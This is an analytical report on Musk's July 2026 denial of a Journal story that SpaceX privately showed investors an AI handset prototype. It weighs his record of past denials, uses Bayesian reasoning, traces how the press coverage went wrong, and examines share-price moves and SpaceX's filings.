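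The July 1 and 2 articles by SiliconANGLE, Tom's Hardware and Rao mention no regulator or shareholder who had objected to the denial, though there had been little time to object. A complaint alone would not show that Musk had said anything untrue. The complainant would need evidence that SpaceX showed investors the prototype, and the Journal's unnamed sources have not provided any publicly.

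## How Musk's earlier denials of press reports turned out

Musk has denied many press reports about his companies. Eight cases from November 2023 to May 2026 meet three conditions: a major news outlet reported a business plan, Musk denied it in his own words, and later documents or events show how the plan turned out. The reports came from Bloomberg, the business channel CNBC, the Financial Times, Reuters and the Journal itself.

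Musk's February 2026 statement that SpaceX was not developing a phone is left out because nothing has settled whether it was true. The denial most like the one in July is left out for the same reason. In September 2023 the Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that Tesla was in early talks about building a factory in Saudi Arabia. Musk replied, "Yet another utterly false article from WSJ," according to the Washington Examiner (2023). He used the same words about the same newspaper in July 2026. The lack of a Saudi factory would not show who was right, since early talks often lead nowhere.

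| Date | Report | Musk's denial | What happened | Was the denial right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bloomberg: SpaceX was discussing a Starlink IPO as soon as late 2024 | "False" | Starlink never listed separately | Yes, on the outcome |
| January 2024 | Financial Times: xAI was seeking as much as $6 billion from investors | "xAI is not raising capital", and he had discussed it with nobody | xAI had raised $6 billion by May | No |
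| April 2024 | Reuters: Tesla had scrapped its $25,000 car | "Reuters is lying (again)" | Tesla has not launched the car | No |
| September 2024 | The Journal: Tesla and xAI had discussed sharing revenue | "not accurate" | Tesla has paid xAI very little | Mostly, on the outcome |
| September and November 2025 | CNBC: xAI was raising $10 billion, then $15 billion | "Fake news", then "false" | xAI announced a $20 billion round in January | No |
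| December 2025 | The Journal: SpaceX insiders would sell shares at an $800 billion valuation | "not accurate" that SpaceX was "raising money at $800B" | SpaceX went ahead with the sale at that valuation | Only on a narrow reading |
| March 2026 | Reuters: SpaceX might leave Robinhood and SoFi out of its IPO | "These reports are false" | Both brokers took part | Yes, on the outcome |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg: SpaceX had cut its target valuation to at least $1.8 trillion | "False" | SpaceX chose a price that valued it at $1.77 trillion | Probably not |

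### Denials that failed

Musk's clearest failed denial concerned Tesla's low-cost car. Tesla first teased the car in September 2020, and many investors considered it a bigger priority than the Cybertruck, according to Fortune (2025). On April 5, 2024, Reuters reported that Tesla had dropped the car to concentrate on robotaxis, citing three unnamed people and internal company messages. Musk replied, "Reuters is lying (again)" (Fortune, 2024). *Elon Musk says Reuters 'lying' in reporting Tesla scrapped plan* (Fox Business, 2024) notes that Reuters stood by its story.

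Reuters returned to the subject in late May 2025, in an article that MyJoyOnline (2025) republished in full. Its unnamed sources said that Musk had canceled the car and that Tesla had told employees about the cancellation weeks before the first Reuters story. Musk's denial confused some senior managers, who asked him whether he had changed his mind, and he told them the project was still canceled.

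Reuters was defending its own reporting and again relied on anonymous sources, so its account of what Musk said in private deserves some caution. But the evidence for the outcome doesn't depend on those sources. Tesla turned to cheaper versions of its existing cars, and its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said publicly that they would "resemble in form and shape the cars we already make." In July 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that Tesla still had not launched the low-cost car.

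Gary Black, a fund manager who invested in Tesla, partly defended Musk. Black told Reuters he hadn't taken the post as a denial, because Musk's "brief and abrupt" comments "can be about anything." One of Reuters' sources also said Tesla keeps its product plans flexible. If Black is right, "Utterly false" could also be about anything, and readers can learn very little from it.

The Tesla case also weakens two arguments for believing the July denial. Musk's reply to Reuters was wrong even though he posted it within minutes, and the legal risk was at least as great then. Tesla was a listed company, investors had built the car into their forecasts, and Musk's post halted a 6% fall in the shares, which closed down 3.6%. Some executives told associates they feared trouble with the SEC. Musk's settlement with the agency required a lawyer to approve certain posts about Tesla in advance, but people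 familiar with his thinking said he had told associates that he posted nothing that needed approval.

Musk's denials about xAI are less dramatic but more numerous. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that the company was in talks with family offices in Hong Kong and was seeking money from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds. Reuters' *Elon Musk says his AI startup xAI not raising capital* (2024) quotes Musk's full denial, in which he said that xAI was not raising capital and that he had had no conversations about it. The month before, xAI had told the SEC that it intended to raise $1 billion and had already sold about $134 million of that, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk's xAI gets $6B in new funding and announces valuation*. The Financial Times' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI* (2024) notes that four months after the denial, xAI had raised $6 billion,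 the same amount the newspaper had first mentioned.

Part of Musk's denial may have been true, since someone else might have held the talks. But the first half was about the company. It would be true if xAI had paused its fundraising in late January, which is a generous assumption because nobody mentioned a pause.

Musk again denied reports of xAI fundraising in 2025. In July, after Bloomberg reported new talks, he wrote that xAI was "not seeking funding right now." On September 19, CNBC reported a $10 billion round at a $200 billion valuation, and Musk replied, "Fake news. xAI is not raising any capital right now," according to The Financial Express' *Musk says xAI is not raising capital after CNBC report* (2025). The same day, Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) cited its own source, who named investors including Valor and the Qatar Investment Authority.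 When CNBC put the round at $15 billion in November, Musk called the report "false," and xAI replied to a request for comment with "Legacy Media Lies," according to Reuters' *Elon Musk says report on xAI's $15 billion fundraise is 'false'* (2025).

On January 6, 2026, xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion, exceeding its $15 billion target. Valor and the Qatar Investment Authority were among the investors. The words "right now" make the September denial easier to defend, because a company can agree terms with investors months before it receives their money. The November denial has no such qualification. It could still be literally true if CNBC described an unfinished round as finished, but CNBC's figure matched the target xAI later gave.

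The last failed denial came a month before the Journal's story about the device. On May 29, 2026, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX, after talking to advisers and investors, was aiming for a valuation of at least $1.8 trillion, down from more than $2 trillion in April. Musk replied "False." Five days later SpaceX announced a price of $135 a share. *SpaceX reveals its share price and record valuation* (Roytburg, 2026) reported a valuation of $1.77 trillion, slightly below the minimum Bloomberg had given. Musk could have meant that SpaceX never had a target above $2 trillion and so had nothing to cut. But anyone who took his reply to mean that SpaceX would seek a much higher valuation was wrong.

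### A denial of something the Journal had not reported

Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to Pursue Share Sale at $800 Billion Valuation* (2025) makes clear that, in the December 2025 case, the Journal had reported a sale of insiders' shares. In this kind of sale, called a secondary sale, employees and early investors sell shares they already own, and the company gets nothing. When a company raises money, by contrast, it sells new shares and keeps the proceeds.

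Musk wrote that "a lot of press" had claimed SpaceX was raising money at a valuation of $800 billion, which he said was not accurate. He said SpaceX had for years made more cash than it spent, and that it bought back shares twice a year so that employees and investors could sell. The following Friday, according to Fortune (2025), Bloomberg saw a company message pricing an insider sale at $421 a share, which valued SpaceX at about $800 billion. The share price was almost double the $212 of the previous July.

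Musk was right that SpaceX was not raising money, and the Journal was right about the sale and its price. Some of the press had muddled the story. IANS's *Elon Musk refutes reports that SpaceX is raising $800 billion* confuses the company's value with the amount it wanted to raise. Musk may have been correcting summaries like that one, but many readers would have concluded that the Journal's number was wrong.

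The July denial answered somebody's summary of a Journal story, so it could be accurate in the same unhelpful way.

### Denials that held up

The strongest example in Musk's favor is his denial of reports about Robinhood and SoFi, two brokers that run popular trading apps. Reuters reported on March 30, 2026, that SpaceX might exclude them from selling its IPO shares to small investors, and Musk called the reports false the next day. In its June 3 prospectus, SpaceX named both as sellers, along with Charles Schwab, Fidelity and Morgan Stanley's retail brokerage. Every eligible customer who asked for shares through these firms got at least one, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026).

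Still, the Reuters story may have been true when it appeared. According to Bloomberg's summary of the story (2026), SpaceX was only considering cutting the two firms out. SpaceX had nine weeks to change its plans before it published the list, and small investors' annoyance at the story would have given it a reason to do so.

The Starlink denial has the same weakness. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that SpaceX was discussing a separate listing for its satellite internet business and had been moving assets into a subsidiary for that purpose. Musk replied, "False." Axios (2023) noted that he had previously said Starlink would go public once its cash flow was more predictable. Starlink did not go public in 2024, and SpaceX eventually listed as a whole. Bloomberg may have been wrong, or SpaceX may have discussed the idea and dropped it.

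The Journal's September 2024 story is more complicated. Its unnamed sources said investors had heard about a proposed deal in which Tesla would license xAI's models, partly to improve Full Self-Driving, and share revenue with xAI. xAI would also develop a voice assistant for Tesla's cars and software for its humanoid robot. Musk replied that Tesla had learned from talking to xAI's engineers but had "no need to license anything from xAI," and that xAI's models were far too big to run on a car's computer (Teslarati, 2024).

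SpaceX's financial disclosures mostly support him. They show that xAI received $2 million from Tesla in 2025 and $1 million in the first four months of 2026, far too little to be a meaningful share of Tesla's software revenue. xAI, in turn, bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025. But SpaceX describes the agreements behind these payments as "commercial, licensing, and support agreements," so Tesla may be licensing something after all. The voice assistant also arrived, at least in part. By June 2026, Tesla owners could ask Grok to plan a route, according to Teslarati.

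Musk began that denial with "Haven't read the article." He was answering another user's summary of it, which he called inaccurate without checking what the Journal had written. He may have read the July 2026 article before he replied, but given his record, no one can assume he did.

In all three of these cases, the outlet had reported talks or an option under consideration, and the plan never happened. That supports Musk's denial but doesn't show that the outlet was wrong. Later evidence did not clearly disprove the outlet's report in any of the eight cases.

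The July story's main claim is that SpaceX had already shown investors a device, so the lack of a product would not vindicate Musk the way the brokers' role in the IPO did.

### How far to trust the tally

In four of the eight cases, Musk's denial turned out to be wrong. In one it was right only on a narrow reading, and in three it matched the outcome. A denial from Musk is therefore not enough to dismiss a report. With only eight cases, though, changing two verdicts would alter the result considerably. This report counts repeated denials of the same fundraising as one case, because counting each xAI denial separately would make his record look worse.

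The sample probably also leans toward his failures, because journalists tend to revisit a denial that proved wrong more often than one that proved correct. Like most commentators, Tom's Hardware cited only a denial that proved wrong, the one about the Tesla car. A search that starts from such articles will find the failures first. The Starlink and broker cases came from a deliberate search for correct denials, and there may well be more like them.

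The earlier cases are also hard to compare with the July report because their subjects differ. Six of the eight are about raising money or selling shares, and executives have ordinary reasons to deny a deal until it is signed. Only the Tesla car case is about a product, and there Musk denied that the product had been cancelled, while in July he denied that SpaceX had shown one to investors. His February denial about the phone would be the natural comparison, but no one can establish whether it was true.

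### How much a denial should change a reader's mind

Musk's denial is evidence against a report only if he is more likely to deny false reports than true ones. If he denied every report, a denial would not be evidence either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, uses the rates at which he denies true and false reports to calculate how much a denial should change the odds that a report is true.

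Suppose a reader is 80% confident in a report before hearing from Musk. Suppose also that he denies 60% of true reports and 90% of false ones. All of these numbers are invented. Now imagine 100 such reports:

- 80 are true, and Musk denies 60% of them, which makes 48.
- 20 are false, and he denies 90% of them, which makes 18.
- He therefore denies 66 reports, of which 48 are true.
- 48 ÷ 66 is about 0.73.

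The calculation is (0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.48 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.73, so the reader's confidence should fall slightly, from 80% to about 73%.

The result is very different for a person who denies nearly every false report and few true ones:

| Invented denial rates | True reports denied, out of 80 | False reports denied, out of 20 | Confidence after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of true, 90% of false | 72 | 18 | 80% |
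| 60% of true, 90% of false | 48 | 18 | 73% |
| 10% of true, 95% of false | 8 | 19 | 30% |

A denial should lower this reader's confidence in the report below 50% only if Musk denies true reports less than a quarter as often as false ones. At the rates in the middle row, he would leave 32 true reports and 2 false ones unanswered, so silence from him should raise the reader's confidence to 94%.

The real rates can't be calculated from the eight cases, because they include only reports that Musk denied. Finding out how often he denies true reports would also require counting the true ones he ignored. But the cases allow a rough check on the last column. In five of them the report was right in substance, or very probably so, and in the other three it may have been. If only 30% of the reports he denies were true, a random sample of eight would contain five or more true ones about 6% of the time.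 The sample isn't random, and its bias toward denials that turned out wrong weakens this result, but it is still some evidence against the view that Musk rarely denies a true story.

The result also depends on the starting figure. At the middle row's rates, a reader who began 50% confident in the Journal's report would fall to 40%. Ideally the starting figure would come from a count of how often the Journal's anonymously sourced business stories turn out to be wrong, but no such count exists, and this section covers too few Journal stories to replace it. Events confirmed the Journal's December 2025 report within about a week, while its reports on Saudi Arabia and on Tesla and xAI described private talks that outsiders still can't check.

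## How the press and the stock market responded

No other outlet appears to have found its own sources for the Journal's report between July 1 and mid-July. Reuters attributed every claim about the prototype to the Journal and added only background. The Gadgeteer reviewed follow-up articles by The Verge, Forbes, TechCrunch, MacRumors and Tom's Hardware and found that none confirmed the device. Campbell's Engadget article also relied on the Journal.

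### Why repetition is not corroboration

MacRumors, Engadget and TechCrunch were summarizing the Journal's story, but Torres (2026), in *Elon Musk Denies SpaceX AI Phone Prototype Report*, wrote that they had covered it "independently" and that the Journal's reporting had therefore probably held up under scrutiny. Torres also credited Engadget with a "crucial detail", that the device could give people access to xAI's models without a smartphone. Campbell had probably inferred this from the Journal's story, but within a day another site was presenting it as new information.

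A tech site that summarizes the Journal will publish much the same article whether or not the device exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would summarize 95% of the Journal's true stories of this kind and 95% of the false ones. Its summary then leaves the odds exactly where they were, and ten more summaries don't change them either. Now suppose that a rival newspaper with its own sources would manage to confirm 30% of the true stories but only 2% of the false ones. One confirmation would multiply the odds by 15 and take a reader from 50% confidence to about 94%. (The effect would be much smaller if both newspapers had talked to the same person.)

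The rival's silence is also weak evidence against the report. At the same rates, a reader who gave the report a 50% chance of being true should lower that to about 42% if the rival confirms nothing. The drop is small because few people would have known about a private showing, and most of them had reasons not to talk.

Mistakes in the coverage also suggest copying. The Gadgeteer dated Musk's "want to die" remark about phones a year too late, as did articles on two Chinese financial sites, *SpaceX“造AI手机”传闻带飞高通 马斯克火速否认浇灭市场热情* (东方财富网, 2026) and *马斯克要造手机？* (杨). MacRumors made a similar error, moving Musk's November 2024 interview with Joe Rogan to November 2025. Writers who had each looked up the dates would be unlikely to make the same kind of error, so they probably shared a source, possibly the Journal article itself.

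### How the details changed

The Journal's headline stated as fact that SpaceX had shown the device, and some sites did the same. MacRumors did so in its headline, although its article attributed the claim to the Journal and included Musk's denial. iClarified's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Develops 'Slimmer Than iPhone' AI Handset Prototype* (2026) appeared at 3:36 p.m. New York time, more than an hour after Musk's post. *Elon Musk's SpaceX could be making an AI device* (Mangalam, 2026) was more cautious. SiliconANGLE's headline was the best of these, opening with "Report:" and closing with "Musk denies it".

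Several reports wrongly implied that SpaceX had not yet gone public. The Gadgeteer wrote that SpaceX "has been laying the groundwork for a public offering". In China, IT之家's *比苹果iPhone要薄* (2026) described the company as still working toward its listing on July 2, 20 days after trading began.

DoNews' shorter item, *SpaceX向投资者展示AI手机原型，厚度超iPhone*, appeared about ten minutes after a Chinese portal posted that article. According to a disclaimer on the page, an AI model generated the text. The item gives the date of the showing as July 1, which is the date of the Journal's article. The device is described as thicker than an iPhone in the headline but thinner in the text. According to the item, the source also revealed no hardware specifications, although the Journal had named the Snapdragon chip.

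The Korean article *WSJ "스페이스X, 아이폰보다 얇고 세련된 AI폰 공개"* (설, 2026) misdated the Journal's story to July 2, US time, as TechRepublic did. It also called the "handset-like device" a smartphone, which makes the story conflict more directly with Musk's February statement that SpaceX was not developing a phone.

By July 6, Musk's denial had been misquoted. TechCentral.ie's *SpaceX is reportedly working on an 'AI device' to rival the smartphone* (2026) quotes him as calling the claims "utterly incorrect", which he did not write. The phrase may have come from translating his words into another language and back. The article also likens the design to a cross between a compact smartphone and the Rabbit R1, a small AI gadget from 2024. Reuters and MacRumors do not report any such description from the Journal. Campbell and Torres had both mentioned Rabbit as a similar company or product, and a later writer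 may have mistaken that for a description of the prototype's appearance.

### "Thinner than an iPhone" and the Tesla Pi phone

Tom's Hardware's headline paraphrased the Journal's "slimmer than an iPhone" as "thinner than an iPhone". Neither version includes a measurement or specifies the iPhone model.

The traceable International Business Times articles add no evidence of a thin SpaceX handset. *Qualcomm Stock Slips After Musk Denies SpaceX AI Device Used Snapdragon Chips* (2026), published in July, covers Qualcomm's shares and takes its account of the device from the Journal. It puts the events on Tuesday instead of Wednesday and calls SpaceX a startup weeks after its stock market listing. It also says Musk denied that any such device used Qualcomm parts, but his two-word post mentioned neither Qualcomm nor chips. The February article, from International Business Times UK, covers the earlier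 Starlink phone rumor and does not mention thinness.

An older article from the same publisher, IBTimes UK's *There Is No Tesla Pi Phone* (2025), rejects the long-running rumor of a Tesla smartphone but replaces it with another in its headline, which says Musk "could be cooking up" a SpaceX Starlink phone. However, the text describes a satellite service for phones that people already own, which would require no new hardware.

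The Tesla Pi phone was a made-up product that spread mainly on social media. Summers, a fact-checker at the Australian news agency AAP, found hundreds of posts in December 2024 claiming that Musk had announced it. Some priced it at $100 and others at $299, and it could supposedly charge itself with sunlight and control the owner's car. Many posts used AI-generated pictures of Musk or made-up quotations, and some linked to scam sites that urged visitors to download suspicious software. An unrelated Serbian company called Tesla does sell phones.

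Summers could check the claim because it was about a public announcement. He searched Musk's posts, Tesla's X account and the company's website and found no such announcement. The same search would prove little about the Journal's report, because a company that shows a prototype privately would probably leave no public trace. The fact-checks are a good reason to distrust pictures of Musk phones, but they have almost no bearing on what investors saw in 2026.

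### What commentators made of it

Campbell thought it was "entirely possible" that SpaceX had shown the device to excite investors, without planning any new direction for the company. SpaceX was about to sell $75 billion of shares, which would fit that explanation. The reported warning that the device might never be built fits less well, because it would dampen the excitement. However, SpaceX's lawyers would probably have wanted a warning anyway.

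Campbell's explanation is compatible with Tom's Hardware's view that a chief executive would hide an early product from competitors, since SpaceX might have wanted only investors to know about it. But in that case Musk would have publicly denied something that a group of investors had seen, and they would have known he was lying. Some of them probably owned SpaceX shares.

This makes a deliberate lie somewhat less likely, but Musk's record weakens the argument. Tesla had reportedly told employees that the low-cost car was canceled before he publicly denied the cancellation.

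The Gadgeteer suggested that SpaceX showed investors only a concept. That would mean nobody has to have lied, but only if Musk was denying that there was a product, not that SpaceX had shown investors something.

TechCentral.ie reported that some observers found the story credible because SpaceX and Tesla can manufacture hardware on a large scale. That capacity makes the device feasible, but it would equally support a rumor about almost anything else the two companies could build.

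### Share prices on July 1 and 2

Traders had about half an hour to act on the Journal's report before Musk denied it. The Next Web reported that Qualcomm's shares rose about 3% on the news, but did not mention that they lost the gain by the end of the day. Chinese reports fill in more of the timeline, including an article by 杨 time-stamped 2:53 a.m. in Beijing (2:53 p.m. in New York).

| New York time | Event | Qualcomm | SpaceX |
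|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, about 2:00 p.m. | The Journal publishes | Rises, at its peak nearly 3.4% up on the day | Not reported |
| July 1, 2:31 p.m. | Musk denies the report | Continues to fall afterward | Not reported |
| July 1, 2:53 p.m. | 杨's article | Already below its peak | Down 7.9%, a new low for the day |
| July 1, 4:00 p.m. | Market closes | $181.92, down 1.55% | Not reported |
| July 2, afternoon | Technology shares sell off | Down as much as 4.5%, then $175.60 | Not reported |

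Qualcomm had closed at $184.79 the day before, so a gain of 3.4% put the shares at about $191. They then lost nearly 5% by the close. The 3.4% is measured from the previous day's close, so the Journal's report may have moved the shares by more or less than that. The available accounts do not give the price just before 2:00 p.m., which is needed to isolate the report's effect.

The wider market explains part of Qualcomm's closing loss. According to AP's *Most US stocks rise, but drops for tech pull Wall Street lower* (2026), the S&P 500 slipped 0.2% that day and the Nasdaq composite fell 0.7%, even though most stocks rose. Qualcomm did about 0.85 percentage points worse than the Nasdaq, but that gap may exaggerate how unusual its fall was, because chip and memory stocks fell steeply, according to a 东方财富网 headline. The brief jump and reversal are much better evidence of a reaction to the news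 than the closing price is.

SpaceX's 7.9% fall is harder to explain. A story about a promising new product should have raised the share price, and a denial should at most have undone the gain. At the IPO valuation, the fall was equivalent to about $140 billion, far too much to blame on an experimental gadget investors had not been counting on. Most of the fall probably had other causes, and some may have come before 2:00 p.m. The Next Web and the two Chinese reports give no figure for Apple, so they don't show whether traders saw the device as a threat to the iPhone.

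The denial is also a poor explanation for the fall in Qualcomm's shares the next day, July 2. By then the shares had already lost everything they gained from the Journal's story, and traders had known about the denial for a day. StockStory's *Why Qualcomm (QCOM) Shares Are Trading Lower Today* (2026) attributes the fall to Musk's post, Qualcomm's removal from several Russell stock indexes, and a wider sell-off in technology. The last two are more plausible causes. Large moves were also common for the shares, with StockStory reporting 22 of more than 5% in the past year.

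StockStory's explanation soon led to another error. 中财网's *马斯克否认SpaceX用高通AI芯片 QCOM股价重挫* (2026) repeats the same prices but moves Thursday's fall to Wednesday, so the fall appears to come immediately after the denial. Like International Business Times, it also says that Musk denied the use of Qualcomm's chips.

### What traders could have known

How far a report moves a share price depends on how likely traders think it is to be true and how much it would be worth if it were. A 3% rise could mean they saw a 30% chance of a deal that would add 10% to Qualcomm's value, or a 10% chance of one that would add 30%. It could also mean they expected other people to buy and hoped to sell to them a few minutes later. Traders could do any of this without knowing whether SpaceX had a prototype. Most had the same information as any other reader of the Journal, so their buying was no more independent of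 the paper's sources than Torres's article was.

Qualcomm's shares had recently risen on another unconfirmed phone story. On April 27 they rose about 7% after the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo posted on X that Qualcomm was working with OpenAI on a smartphone chip, according to Briefs' *Qualcomm Surged 7% On A Report It's Building Smartphone Chips For OpenAI* (2026). By July 1, Saleem was reporting that OpenAI appeared to have chosen a chip from Qualcomm's competitor MediaTek instead.

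The drop after Musk's post shows only that some traders believed him or expected others to. His earlier denial about Tesla's low-cost car also moved Tesla's shares, even though it was mistaken.

Unusual buying of Qualcomm before 2:00 p.m. would have been more informative, because it could have come from people who already knew about the device. But those buyers might have known only that the Journal was about to publish.

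## What SpaceX's filings and earnings calls show

Unlike traders, SpaceX knows whether it had a prototype, and US law makes it liable for material errors in what it tells investors. Its filings and earnings calls from May to October 2026 are mostly about rockets, satellites, AI computing and a mobile service for other companies' phones. A handheld AI device is not among the main plans they describe.

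### Products and plans in the prospectus

SpaceX confidentially sent the SEC a first draft on March 30, according to its *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1* (2026). It published the prospectus on May 20, amended it on June 3 and filed the final version on June 12, according to Orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026).

The growth strategies in the May version included expanding Starlink Mobile, making money from a consumer AI platform, putting AI computing in orbit, and manufacturing on the moon, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). SpaceX also named space tourism as a future market. Of these, only the consumer AI platform could plausibly include an AI device, but the term more naturally refers to Grok and X, which already sell subscriptions and advertising.

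SpaceX has told investors about plans for factories on the moon, so caution about speculative plans would not by itself explain leaving out a handheld device. Secrecy might, because a competitor could copy a device much sooner than a moon factory.

The market estimates in the prospectus section "Our Market Opportunity" are slightly stronger evidence against a firm plan for a device. SpaceX claimed a total market of $28.5 trillion, which it called the largest in human history, according to Fortune (2026). AI made up $26.5 trillion of this, including $760 billion for consumer subscriptions. According to Stocktwits, the AI estimate has four categories: infrastructure, business applications, consumer subscriptions and digital advertising. SpaceX did not include a category for consumer device sales, although doing so would have increased the total.

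The estimate for Starlink Mobile, $740 billion, also seems to leave no room for handsets. SpaceX assumed average revenue of $8 per user per month, according to a SpaceNews article that ISS Tracker republished, *SpaceX IPO filing casts Starlink Mobile as future wireless challenger*. That is $96 a year, so service fees alone would produce $740 billion if there were about 7.7 billion subscriptions. (This is close to the population of the whole world, and SpaceX had excluded China and Russia, so the estimate is generous even without any hardware.)

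Stocktwits reports that SpaceX planned to spend the money from its IPO on AI computing, launch sites, satellites and "general corporate purposes". The last category could cover almost anything. A hypothetical experimental device that cost $50 million would use 0.06% of the IPO's net proceeds.

These lists show that a device was not one of SpaceX's headline plans, but they can't rule out a brief mention of experimental hardware somewhere in a long document.

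### Who would make the phones

SpaceX told prospective shareholders that Starlink Mobile had no direct contracts with phone makers, according to Fierce Network's *What the SpaceX IPO filing says about Starlink Mobile’s wireless ambitions*. The company expected mobile carriers, which buy phones in large numbers, to drive adoption. The service would connect to standard smartphones, but its long-term success would depend partly on future phone upgrades, according to *SpaceX IPO filing positions Starlink Mobile as next-generation wireless competitor*, a summary by the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body.

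In 2025, after the first EchoStar deal, Musk said phones would need upgrades to use the frequencies SpaceX was buying. Chipmakers would have to modify their chips, which he and other executives thought would take about two years, according to Wccftech. He said SpaceX was working with phone makers to add the frequencies.

So SpaceX had a practical reason to be interested in phone hardware, and it needed chip companies such as Qualcomm to cooperate. A sample device would be a natural way to test the new frequencies or demonstrate them to investors. That would explain a Snapdragon prototype, but there is no evidence that SpaceX did this. The company publicly described a plan to get other manufacturers to build the phones.

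### A large plan that the prospectus left out

SpaceNews noticed that the May prospectus also left out a possibility SpaceX had previously raised, combining its satellites with a network on the ground, which would improve coverage inside buildings. A month later, the Financial Times's sources said SpaceX might build such a network. On August 4 Shotwell said publicly that SpaceX would "definitely intend to build out the terrestrial component", according to the company's transcript.

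SpaceX left its plans for a national mobile network out of the prospectus in May and confirmed them in August, which is the best reason not to read much into the prospectus's omission of a device. Even if built cheaply, the network would be a far bigger undertaking than a prototype. On the August call, Evercore ISI analyst Kutgun Maral thought that becoming a full fourth US carrier would imply well over $100 billion of investment, though Shotwell expected to spend much less.

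The comparison is imperfect because SpaceX may have decided on the network only after May, and anyone who knew about the EchoStar purchase could have guessed that a ground network was possible.

### What SpaceX could show investors in private

US law normally stops a company from offering shares before it has filed a registration statement. SEC Rule 163B, in force since December 2019, lets a company considering an IPO, or a bank acting for it, meet certain investors before or after filing to find out whether they might buy. The investors must be institutions, such as funds with at least $100 million invested in securities, or smaller ones that pass an asset test.

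The company doesn't have to file what it shows at these meetings. SEC staff can ask for copies of written material, and often do, but those copies generally stay out of the public record.

Rule 433 covers most written and recorded sales material outside the prospectus once a company has filed its registration statement. This material is called a free writing prospectus, and the company usually has to file it. SpaceX reported the launch of its IPO website in its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) and attached a "hype video" it had posted on X.

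The SEC treats a live roadshow meeting as a spoken communication, so executives can show slides without filing them, provided they don't leave copies behind. If the company records a roadshow presentation for an IPO, it must either file the recording or put a version online for everyone. The public version has to cover the same general subjects as the private ones, but it doesn't have to match them item by item. An object that an executive passed around a meeting room would probably count as part of the live presentation.

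The Journal's sources did not date the showing precisely. If it happened in January, before the first draft went to the SEC, SpaceX could have relied on Rule 163B or treated it as an ordinary private meeting. In the spring, it could have relied on Rule 163B, and from June 4 it could have shown the device at a live roadshow meeting. None of these would normally lead to a public filing, so the lack of one is very weak evidence against the Journal's report.

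SpaceX stated in its prospectus that neither it nor its banks had authorized anyone to give investors information beyond the prospectus and its authorized free writing prospectuses. This does not rule out a demonstration, because companies put the same sentence in nearly every American prospectus, mainly to limit their responsibility for what other people tell buyers. Shotwell's reported remarks about a consumer mobile service suggest that conversations with investors went beyond these documents.

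### Misleading statements and the duty to disclose

A company is responsible for what it tells investors, even at a private demonstration. Under Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in a public offering can demand their money back, with interest, if the seller misled them about a material fact in the prospectus or orally. Unlike a plaintiff under Rule 10b-5, they don't have to prove that the seller lied on purpose. The seller can avoid liability by proving that it did not know about the error and could not have discovered it with reasonable care.

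Suppose an executive told a fund manager that the prototype ran on SpaceX's own operating system, when it was an Android phone with a custom screen. If that detail was material and the fund then bought shares in the IPO, SpaceX might owe it a refund, even if the executive made an honest mistake.

Congress gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, but it excluded IPOs from that protection. Clear warnings therefore matter more in an IPO, because courts are reluctant to find that a forecast misled a buyer who had heard exactly why it might fail. The caveats the Journal's sources described fit the law well, though an outsider with some IPO experience could easily have invented them.

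SpaceX probably did not have to mention the project in the prospectus. The SEC asks companies to describe the progress of new products only when it is material to understanding the business as a whole. A project this early and small would probably not meet that standard, and it might not meet the one in *Basic* either.

A company can't legally tell favored buyers an important fact and leave it out of the prospectus. If the Journal's account is right, SpaceX either considered the device too minor to disclose or took a legal risk. The first seems more likely, since executives often show visitors things that are interesting but financially trivial.

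### The August 4 earnings call

SpaceX held its first earnings call as a public company almost five weeks after the Journal's report. Nobody on the call, including the analysts, mentioned a SpaceX handset or AI device, according to the transcript SpaceX published.

Phones came up only as devices that Starlink Mobile would connect to. Shotwell confirmed the 2027 launch date for the new mobile satellites and said service would begin at the end of that year. The existing service used about 5 megahertz of spectrum, and the EchoStar purchase would provide 65, or 13 times as much. She also expected about ten times as many satellites.

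For the ground network, Shotwell suggested attaching small cellular base stations to the equipment that holds customers' Starlink dishes. Musk added that the dishes already sit on roofs with a clear view of the surrounding area, so they could connect "directly to cell phones on the ground". Neither said which phones would support the EchoStar frequencies.

The executives discussed future plans. Musk promised Grok 5 by the end of the year and AI satellites in 2027, and talked about building factories on the moon. While discussing data centers, he also said SpaceX and Tesla were probably the two best hardware companies outside China, but he did not take that opportunity to mention a new device.

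But they did hold some things back. Shotwell refused to discuss the cost of the ground network. When shareholders asked about future products from Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX was buying, Musk said he would probably make announcements outside the earnings call, because he did not want to get ahead of regulators. He might also reveal any device outside an earnings call.

The analysts' silence about the device is a little more informative than the executives'. Eight analysts asked questions, and all but Maral worked for banks named on the cover of the IPO prospectus. Banks keep their analysts apart from the staff who sell shares, so those seven may not have known what investors saw in private. But they had all had a month to read the Journal's story, and each asked about something else.

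The analysts' choice of questions doesn't show that they believed Musk. An analyst who gets one or two questions will ask about whatever matters most for the company's revenue, and Musk and Johnsen had just predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by December. The call also included four questions from individual shareholders, but SpaceX chose those from a larger pool, and the transcript doesn't show whether anyone had submitted one about the device.

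### October and after

On the third-quarter call on October 20, the company again described a mobile service that would combine satellites with a ground network, and it forecast that its connectivity business could eventually bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to *SpaceX eyes “hundreds of billions” of Starlink revenue* (Blackman, 2026). Investing.com's summary, *Earnings call transcript* (2026), lists the company's main businesses as launch, connectivity and "super intelligence", the new name for AI.

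SpaceX almost certainly did not announce a device launch that day, because the press would have covered it widely. Reporters could more easily have missed a brief remark about experimental hardware, so the October call is weaker evidence than the August one.

The October results also help explain why investors might not have been asking about the device. Quarterly revenue had reached $14.6 billion, almost double the previous quarter's. If SpaceX sold a million devices in three months at $500 each (both numbers are invented), the sales would add only about 3.4% to that revenue.

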